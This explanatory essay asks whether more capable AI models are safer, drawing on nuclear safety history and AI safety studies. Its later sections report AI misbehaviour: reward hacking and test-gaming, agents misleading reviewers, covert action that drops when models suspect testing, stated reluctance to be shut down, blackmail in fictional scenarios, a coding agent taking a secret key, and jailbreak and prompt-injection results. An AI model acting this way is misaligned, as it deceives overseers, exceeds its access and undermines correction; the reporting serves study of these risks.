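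The improvement in safety is less certain. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect that was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in 2019. Neither study found that safety got worse.

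Hausman argues that owners improved maintenance because they had more to lose from a shutdown. But this incentive works only if a regulator will shut an unsafe plant, and it works best for small failures, because the law limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophe. The legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer (2011) makes a similar argument about Fukushima, the Japanese plant that a tsunami destroyed in 2011. He notes that huge earthquakes and tsunamis strike that coast every century, and argues that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, accepted the danger because it would never have had to pay the full cost of a meltdown.

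A plant can also have good routine figures while in serious danger. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The regulator had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run for several more weeks. The damage did not show up in counts of emergency shutdowns, because the reactor had been running smoothly.

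### Safer explosives for nuclear weapons

Weapon designers faced a more direct conflict between safety and performance. A nuclear weapon contains conventional explosives, which can go off in a fire or a crash and scatter plutonium even without a nuclear explosion. This happened in 1966, when an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain, and again in 1968, when another crashed near Thule in Greenland.

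American laboratories developed explosives that are far less likely to detonate by accident, and the armed forces began to use them in nuclear weapons in the 1970s. These explosives release less energy per kilogram, so a warhead needs more of them, which makes it larger and heavier. A missile must then carry fewer warheads, carry lower-yield warheads or fly a shorter distance.

In December 1990, a panel of physicists chaired by Sidney Drell told Congress that only about a quarter of the American stockpile had the safer explosives. The navy had kept the older kind for the W88, a new warhead for its submarine missiles, where space and weight were especially limited. When the government refurbished the W88 three decades later, it again used the older kind.

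The navy had reasons for its choice, since its warheads travel by sea and its crews handle them under strict procedures. Still, the armed forces turned down a more accident-resistant weapon for some of their most important missiles because it would have performed worse. Accepting a small risk of an accident doesn't reduce a missile's range, whereas it can hurt the performance of a power station.

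### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Safety kept pace with output at American nuclear power stations under conditions that are fairly hard to meet. Accidents were survivable, other operators heard about them, a regulator could shut down a reactor, and failures cost the owner money.

AI companies also lose money when their products fail, at least when the failure harms a customer. A company that sells a coding agent, for example, has a financial reason to stop it from deleting customers' files. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak sees some truth in the idea that safety will "take care of itself", since customers will pay for it as they give AI more critical work. But he warns that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances. The incentive is also weaker when the victim isn't a customer, because the developer still gets paid if, say,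 a criminal uses its model to defraud a pensioner.

An AI developer can watch how a model behaves across millions of conversations and release a corrected version within weeks, while reactor owners may need years to replace a faulty part. But developers can fix only the failures that someone notices, and they can't correct copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Developers also need to learn from their rivals' failures. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* says a common reaction to accidents abroad is that "we don’t build our reactors that way". AI developers could easily dismiss failures in each other's models the same way.

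AI regulation is much weaker than nuclear regulation. The United States has no AI agency that can station inspectors inside a company and order it to switch off a system. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a developer withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, but by then the model may already have done harm.

The hardest condition to meet may be that accidents are survivable. Even the jet engine became reliable only after crashes had killed thousands of people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers could not learn from accidents with superintelligence in this way. Developers can experiment safely only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but their methods must also work on the first system strong enough to do so, which will have options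 that no earlier system had. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures beforehand. Weaker systems may deceive their overseers or resist correction in ways that researchers can study without risking everyone's lives. Space engineers prepare in the same way, and many of their probes work the first time. LeCun would go further and deny that any single failure could be decisive.

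Christiano's reply is good if the dangerous system behaves much like its predecessors. It is weaker if a capable system can recognise a test and behave well until it no longer has to, because passing the tests would then be poor evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

Before the first nuclear bomb test in 1945, scientists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, a question they could not settle by trial and error. They calculated that burning nitrogen would lose heat faster than it produced it, even under pessimistic assumptions, so the fire would die out. They could trust this answer because they already understood the physics well enough to calculate both rates. AI researchers have no comparable theory that predicts what a new system will try to do, so they have to rely much more on what they learn from weaker systems.

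## Why might a more capable AI system be a safer one?

Leaders of AI companies have used this need to learn from existing systems as an argument for building more capable ones. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capability separately. He wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But he also thought it was important to increase the ratio of safety progress to capability progress.

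Safety can fall further behind capability even as the ratio of safety progress to capability progress rises. Suppose capability advances by 100 units every year, while safety advances by 20 in the first year and 50 in the second. The ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but over the two years safety falls 130 units behind. In reality, nobody has a common unit for the two, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI has met Altman's condition.

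Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a more detailed case for studying frontier models. It argues that the most serious problems may arise only in systems with nearly human abilities, that some safety methods don't work at all on small models, and that researchers need to see how well their methods work as models grow. The company admitted that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the decision to do this research a balancing act.

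Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that scaling and safety are "two snakes that are coiled with each other". His example was debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge an answer they couldn't have worked out alone. He and his colleagues wrote about the idea at OpenAI in 2018, but models at the time were too incoherent to debate properly.

Amodei and Altman have both since called for capability to advance more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Altman agreed, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic expects capabilities to improve rapidly and says it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness.

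They still think safety research needs capable models. Amodei calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he stressed the need to stay at the frontier, whereas now he thinks researchers have plenty to study and are short of time. He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

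So neither man claims that capability brings safety by itself. But there are at least five ways in which it might help.

### Fewer mistakes

A more capable model has learned more facts, follows instructions more consistently and checks its own work better. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's answers were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than those of its earlier model o3. OpenAI tested both on requests typical of ChatGPT users and let GPT-5 reason before answering.

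Progress hasn't been steady, though. On an OpenAI test about public figures, o3 answered 59% of questions correctly, up from 47% for its predecessor, o1, but it also made things up 33% of the time, up from 16%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false.

People also check a reliable model less carefully. Suppose a model makes a mistake in one answer out of 20 and its user catches nine out of ten mistakes. Then 0.5% of the answers contain a mistake that the user misses. If a better model makes a mistake in one answer out of 500 and the user stops checking, the figure is 0.2%. A 25-fold drop in mistakes has therefore reduced missed mistakes only 2.5-fold.

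A model's mistakes can even protect people when the user is dangerous. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts, studying whether models could supply the steps of a biological attack that are hard to find in textbooks. The models of 2023 usually couldn't, and when they could, they still sometimes invented details, which Amodei called "the thing that's keeping us safe".

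### A better grasp of what people mean

People leave most of what they want out of their instructions. Someone who asks an AI agent to free up space on a laptop doesn't want to lose the family photos, and a model that infers this is safer than one that takes the request literally.

The classic evidence that training can make a model follow instructions better is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They began with GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received and often ignored the request. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own answers. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, then rewarded GPT-3 for answers that the second model predicted people would prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback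 (RLHF).

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the text provided, InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

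Altman's essay cites the shift from GPT-3 to InstructGPT as an early example of OpenAI's progress towards aligned models. But the experiment is poor evidence that capability causes alignment, since GPT-3 was much larger and less aligned. The feedback used to train InstructGPT made the difference. InstructGPT was also better at following bad instructions, and produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when researchers asked for it.

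A model that understands an instruction may still not follow it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. In one, it was supposed to make a program faster, but it found the answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned that. When the testers asked afterwards whether its behaviour fitted the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. The model understood what people meant, but it pursued high scores because training had rewarded them.

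### Reasoning about written rules

A model that reasons before it answers can also reason about what it should refuse. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues explain how OpenAI trained its reasoning models to do this:

1. They took a reasoning model without safety training, showed it OpenAI's written safety rules together with a user's request, and had it reason about the rules before answering.
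2. A second model, which also had the rules, graded the answers, and the researchers kept the good ones.
3. They deleted the rules from the requests and trained the model on what was left, so that it learned to recall the rules unprompted.
4. In a last round of training, the grader rewarded good answers without seeing the reasoning behind them. Rewarding the reasoning might have taught the model to write reasoning that merely looked good.

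In one example, a user asks in cipher how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model deciphers the message, recalls the rule against helping with crime, and refuses. A weaker model might have failed to decipher the message, or answered it without recognizing that it asked for help with a crime.

OpenAI reported that o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, responded safely to 93% of a set of difficult harmful requests, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. Another test used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and counted only the most effective tenth of them for each request. On that test, o1-preview scored 0.84 out of 1 for safety and GPT-4o scored 0.22. But OpenAI was testing its own products, and the figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning because the two models differed in more than their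 safety training.

The same ability can help a model deceive people. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, used deliberative alignment to teach models not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from users. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in a smaller model.

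However, the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested and more often when they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. It was large enough that some would probably remain, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

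### Better tools for overseeing and studying models

People can't read everything AI systems write, and they will understand less of it as the systems surpass them. More capable models could help people check it.

Some evidence now supports using debate between AI models to help people find correct answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The researchers increased persuasiveness without further training, for example by having a debater draft several arguments and using a model to pick the most convincing one. However, the debaters could quote the story,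 and software marked which quotations were genuine. Debaters arguing about whether an AI system has hidden goals would have no such text to quote.

Capable models can also help researchers look inside other models. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 explain what each of the 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2 responds to, and then tested how well each explanation predicted the neuron's behaviour. More capable models wrote better explanations, but only a little over 1,000 of GPT-4's, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Amodei told Patel that he hadn't expected even this kind of research to depend so much on powerful models.

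He compared it to an X-ray because it examines a model without changing it. He warned developers never to train a model to look good in this examination, since they would then lose their independent check on it.

### Automated alignment researchers

The most ambitious tool would be an AI system that does the safety research itself. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic notes that frontier models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can also speed up alignment research. Two experiments from early 2026 were encouraging. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an agent that reduced several safety failures in language models with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

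In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, saw the score and tried again, sharing their results as they went.

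The agents knew which tests they had to improve on but never saw the questions. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before it ran. For each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the results of the three to five tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. An agent that closed 75% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so it couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easy tests.

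The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually reduced the fault in simulated conversations where another AI system tried to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

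Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The fairest reading is that agents can try many more ideas than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour the researchers paid people.

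The agents mostly refined known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on an approach published in 2023. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about what its method did. The researchers excluded these attempts and warn that a future system might hide its cheating better.

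In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before that model had received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result is the most relevant to whether each generation of AI could help align the next. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's score on the same kind of simulated conversation that the researchers used to compare the two versions, while Anthropic's training had many other aims.

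The study covers only faults that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive the extensive further training on other tasks that frontier models usually receive. They also expect progress to get harder. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour, but some faults may appear only when a model works alone for days. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, automated research could speed up both and still lower the ratio that Altman wanted to raise.

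Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues raise a different problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Much alignment research has no conclusive test of whether an answer is right, so people must judge it, and often they can't judge it well. AI systems doing this research could then produce convincing work that contains a serious error, without intending to deceive, and developers would go ahead believing the next system was safe.

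Adding more AI reviewers may not help. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing an error. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all five miss the same one is about 0.03%. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance is close to 20%. Teams of agents may also have other problems, since Anthropic researchers found that they produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

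Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, doubts that automated research will be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He doesn't think companies are a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the work.

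### What customers pay for

Companies also have a commercial incentive to align their models, since customers will pay for AI that does as they ask. Anthropic argued in 2023 that RLHF was real safety research even though it made money, and that showing how alignment makes models more valuable might encourage other developers to invest in alignment.

But customers can reward only the behaviour they see, and they don't always prefer the safer answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so the company went ahead. People complained publicly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

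In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this preference through experiments with 1,604 people. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its model on customers' ratings could easily make the model worse for those customers.

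OpenAI's customers noticed the flattery, but they could not have noticed that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. A company that spent months looking for this fault would have no improvement that customers could see.

### The alignment tax

How strongly commercial incentives encourage developers to align their systems depends on the alignment tax, which is what developers give up to make a system aligned. They may spend more on training, spend more each time they run the model, or accept a less capable model. Deliberative alignment, for example, raises running costs because the model has to work through the rules before it answers.

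InstructGPT's alignment tax was low. Its feedback training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The model got worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text into the training. People strongly preferred the resulting model to GPT-3, so the training improved the product overall.

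In this training, contractors can reward a model for being helpful, harmless, or both, but most of the commercial gain probably comes from rewarding helpfulness. A developer who wanted only profit could train for helpfulness and skip harmlessness. So even if a safe model is worth more than an untrained one, a slightly less safe model may be worth more than either.

Safety training can reduce a model's reasoning ability, and the size of the loss depends on the method. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 32 billion weights to refuse harmful requests immediately. The model then gave almost no harmful answers, but its accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 30 percentage points. When they instead used training examples that included reasoning before the response, accuracy fell by only about 7 points, but harmful answers fell by only about half.

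Later work further reduced the loss in reasoning ability. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used just 1,000 carefully chosen examples of reasoning about written safety rules. Safety scores rose by 40% on average, and reasoning scores fell by 1.1%. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) avoided most of the loss by keeping the model's original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. All these models were much smaller than frontier models, and the researchers mainly tested whether the models refused harmful requests, which is a small part of alignment.

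The August 2026 study supports the same conclusion, with a reservation. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly worsened a model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and the agents found successful methods for all ten faults. But a method failed this check only if the loss was too large to be explained by chance, so methods that caused small losses could pass, as could methods that harmed untested abilities. The human ideas show that fixing a fault can still substantially reduce a model's other abilities. For three of the seven faults on which human ideas were tested, every idea either failed the check or closed none of the gap.

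## Do more capable models score better on safety?

If capability makes AI systems safer in any of these ways, more capable models should usually do better on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many safety tests mostly measure general ability. If so, a company could train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

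### How to compare capability with safety

Ren and colleagues needed one capability score per model, so they combined the results of 12 tests covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. They first put all the tests on the same scale by giving each an average of zero and the same spread across models. They then looked for the weighted sum of the results that varied most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. For each model,

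capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where the z's are the model's rescaled results and the w's are the weights, whose squares add up to one. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at medicine and logic, this one score captures most of the differences between them. It captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

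The researchers then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to zero if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, it equals

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place and the middle one doesn't differ at all, so the squares add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24), which is 0.8.

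That would be a strong link, because the capability tests correlated with each other at only 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low.

### What the 2024 comparison found

The table gives some of their results. A higher score always means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
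|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on overseeing AI) | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (two tests) | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Coping with misleading or altered text (three tests) | 0.82, 0.66, 0.46 |
| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | 0.33, 0.29, −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −0.28, −0.31, −0.43 |
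| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for chemical, cyber or biological attacks | −0.81, −0.86, −0.88 |

About half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. Many of these measure what a model knows. A model can learn from its training data which actions people consider wrong, and still do them. When the researchers measured what models did in adventure games or with users who held mistaken opinions, more capable models tended to behave worse. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and behaviour cautiously, and warn against relying on it without measuring how each test correlates with capability.

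The design of the weapons tests almost guarantees their results, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology. The tests measure what a model could tell an attacker if its safeguards failed, but not whether it would share that information.

The formula used to compute a safety score can also determine whether the score tracks capability. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), where lower is better. Suppose one model always assigns 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.09 versus 0.24) because it is right more often.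 Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a purer measure of calibration.

Companies have made similar mistakes in public. One test of social bias uses ambiguous questions to reveal bias and, as a control, questions whose text gives the answer. Scores on the control questions correlated with capability at 0.77, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety.

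The high correlations partly support the claim that capability improves safety. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more reliable, and Ren and colleagues expect properties like this to improve as models grow. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models grow. But they point out that a more capable model can do more damage if misused, so better scores on truthfulness do not imply that overall risk is falling.

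The tests of human preference are weaker support because people prefer competent answers. Calling those answers "aligned" relies on the loose definition of alignment, under which almost any gain in capability counts as a gain in alignment.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The models in that study are now more than two years old, and developers have since changed how they train models. Later studies use different tests, so none exactly repeats the original.

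*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how often models choose to use dangerous capabilities when a simulation gives them the chance. Safety had a correlation of about 0.10 with general ability as rated by users of a public comparison site. Differences in general ability would then account for only about 1% of the variation in safety. Models did worst in cybersecurity and in self-proliferation, which means a system spreading copies of itself.

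Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, evaluated up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on safety tests for AI agents. In one test, models judged whether records of an agent's actions were safe, and those with more general knowledge did better (a correlation of 0.71). But the study's published figures for 18 models imply much weaker links when the model itself was the agent. Scientific knowledge had a correlation of about 0.3 with resisting malicious instructions planted in the agent's material, and about 0.1 with not carrying out harmful tasks.

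Llama-3.1-8B had the safest score on harmful tasks and ranked second from bottom on scientific knowledge. The safety score depends on how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model can look safe because it refuses or because it isn't good enough to finish. This kind of test can make weak models look better behaved than they are and hide real improvements in stronger ones.

In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The same measure of knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success in ordinary retail tasks. Some of the weaker models may have missed the opportunity for blackmail, so the negative correlation doesn't prove that weaker models are less inclined to cause harm.

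Wang and colleagues also found that a small sample can mislead. Among seven models, those that flagged fewer harmless records as unsafe tended to do worse at avoiding harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

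Even a single test can be misleading. The official score for judging records combines precision, the share of the model's warnings that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that it catches. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and scores

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

That beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored, although the program can't tell a safe record from an unsafe one.

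Different safety tests often rank models differently too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 tests rank models. Tests of the same capability mostly ranked models similarly, but the rankings from different tests of refusal or bias often had a correlation near or below zero. The study doesn't conclude that the safety tests are bad, since refusing one kind of request may have little to do with refusing another. But a company with many such tests to choose from can probably find one on which its newest model looks safer.

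### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation across models can't show that greater capability made them safer. An experiment could show this by making a frontier model more capable while leaving its safety training unchanged, but companies rarely run one.

A correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't show how much safer the models became. If safety scores rise from 98.0% to 98.1% to 98.2% as models become more capable, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the scores have barely changed. Models may also behave differently outside the test, especially if they can tell when they are being tested.

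A correlation across all models can also hide differential progress. For example, a 2026 model might have the same capability score as a 2025 model but do 15 points better on safety.

It is therefore more useful to track particular kinds of safety from one model to the next and to ask what else changed between them.

### Safeguards against misuse

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by measuring how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. In one comparison, the experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. This is a large improvement, but the experts eventually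 found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

AISI found little connection between how capable a model was and how well its safeguards worked. How well they worked depended more on how much effort the developer had put into them and on the kind of misuse.

Results since then are mixed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. That spring, its experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A more capable model from a leading company could therefore still be jailbroken within a working day. The drop from the earlier seven hours to six doesn't show that safeguards got weaker, because the two tests covered different kinds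 of misuse.

OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each launch since February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. It trained its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, against attacks that other AI systems generated. The security firm Gray Swan then tested whether instructions hidden in web pages, files or software could turn the model against its user. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

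These are real improvements, and they came from work aimed at particular threats. A company that had put the same effort into making its model faster would probably not have made them.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data has also produced a mixed result. In October 2026, AISI reported that this effectively and selectively removed dangerous abilities from protein models (AI systems that work with the building blocks of living things). But the protection may not last if someone fine-tunes the model.

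### More reasoning can produce more errors

Developers have made models more capable partly by letting them reason for longer before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes the answers worse. "Inverse scaling" is the general term for results getting worse as something that normally improves them increases.

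In one of their tasks, models were told that a person had an apple and an orange, given an irrelevant probability about the apple's variety, and asked how many fruits the person had. The answer is two, but some Claude models became more likely to get such questions wrong the longer they reasoned, because they tried to use the probability. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distraction better but were more easily misled by problems that resembled famous puzzles. In another task, models had to predict students' grades, and with longer reasoning some relied less on study time, a sensible clue, and more on less useful ones.

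Gema and colleagues also asked models about being switched off, and Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more reluctance when it reasoned for longer. That is evidence about what the model says when asked, and much weaker evidence about what it would do. The researchers built these tasks to expose cases where longer reasoning makes results worse. On most difficult problems, extra reasoning helps, which is why developers use it.

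*The Hot Mess of AI*, which Hägele, Gema and colleagues published in 2026, asks what kind of mistakes models make as they become more capable. They had models attempt the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs on every attempt, as when a rifle with bent sights always shoots to the left. Variance is the scatter between attempts. The researchers define "incoherence" as variance's share of the total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4. Its error is 20 and its incoherence is 20%. If a larger model reduces both squared bias and variance to 2, the error falls to 4 but incoherence rises to 50%. The larger model is much more accurate, but its remaining mistakes are harder to predict.

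One study found that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were usually more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on the hardest tasks they were often equally or less coherent. If the pattern continues, failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make a patient, scheming system less likely, but unpredictable errors are also harder to catch in testing. Averaging over several attempts reduces these errors, but it isn't possible when an agent takes an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

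### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Astra is a useful test case because it is much more capable than Sol and its safety has been measured in unusual detail. Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with the model. A lower figure is safer in every row.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a second AI system that has blocked its action | 5% | 0% |
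| Looks for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a forbidden decoy when a hacking task is too hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions from a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office work, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completes an unrequested attack on outside software in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
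| Reshapes its written reasoning when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first six rows are strong evidence that a more capable model can also be better aligned. OpenAI built several of these tests after Astra had finished training, so the company could not have trained the model on them directly. Astra was also more honest about its work than Sol, which misreported what it had done in coding tasks about four times as often and failed to mention a broken search tool about ten times as often.

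The office tests also show that instructions can substitute for alignment. When OpenAI gave both models a written policy on when to ask the user for permission, Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Users normally get the version with the policy, so the difference between the two models is smaller in practice than in the table.

The improvement cannot be credited to capability alone. OpenAI says it changed Astra's pretraining data and the way it graded the model during later training, specifically to improve alignment. It also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. Separating the effect of capability from that of safety training would require results for a version of Astra with Sol's safety training, and nobody has published any.

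The coding figures come from a simulation of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given its coding agent. Serious flags fell from 73 to 34. In one of the 34, the user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. Astra also searched for passwords and keys more often than Sol did, though most other kinds of misbehaviour became less common.

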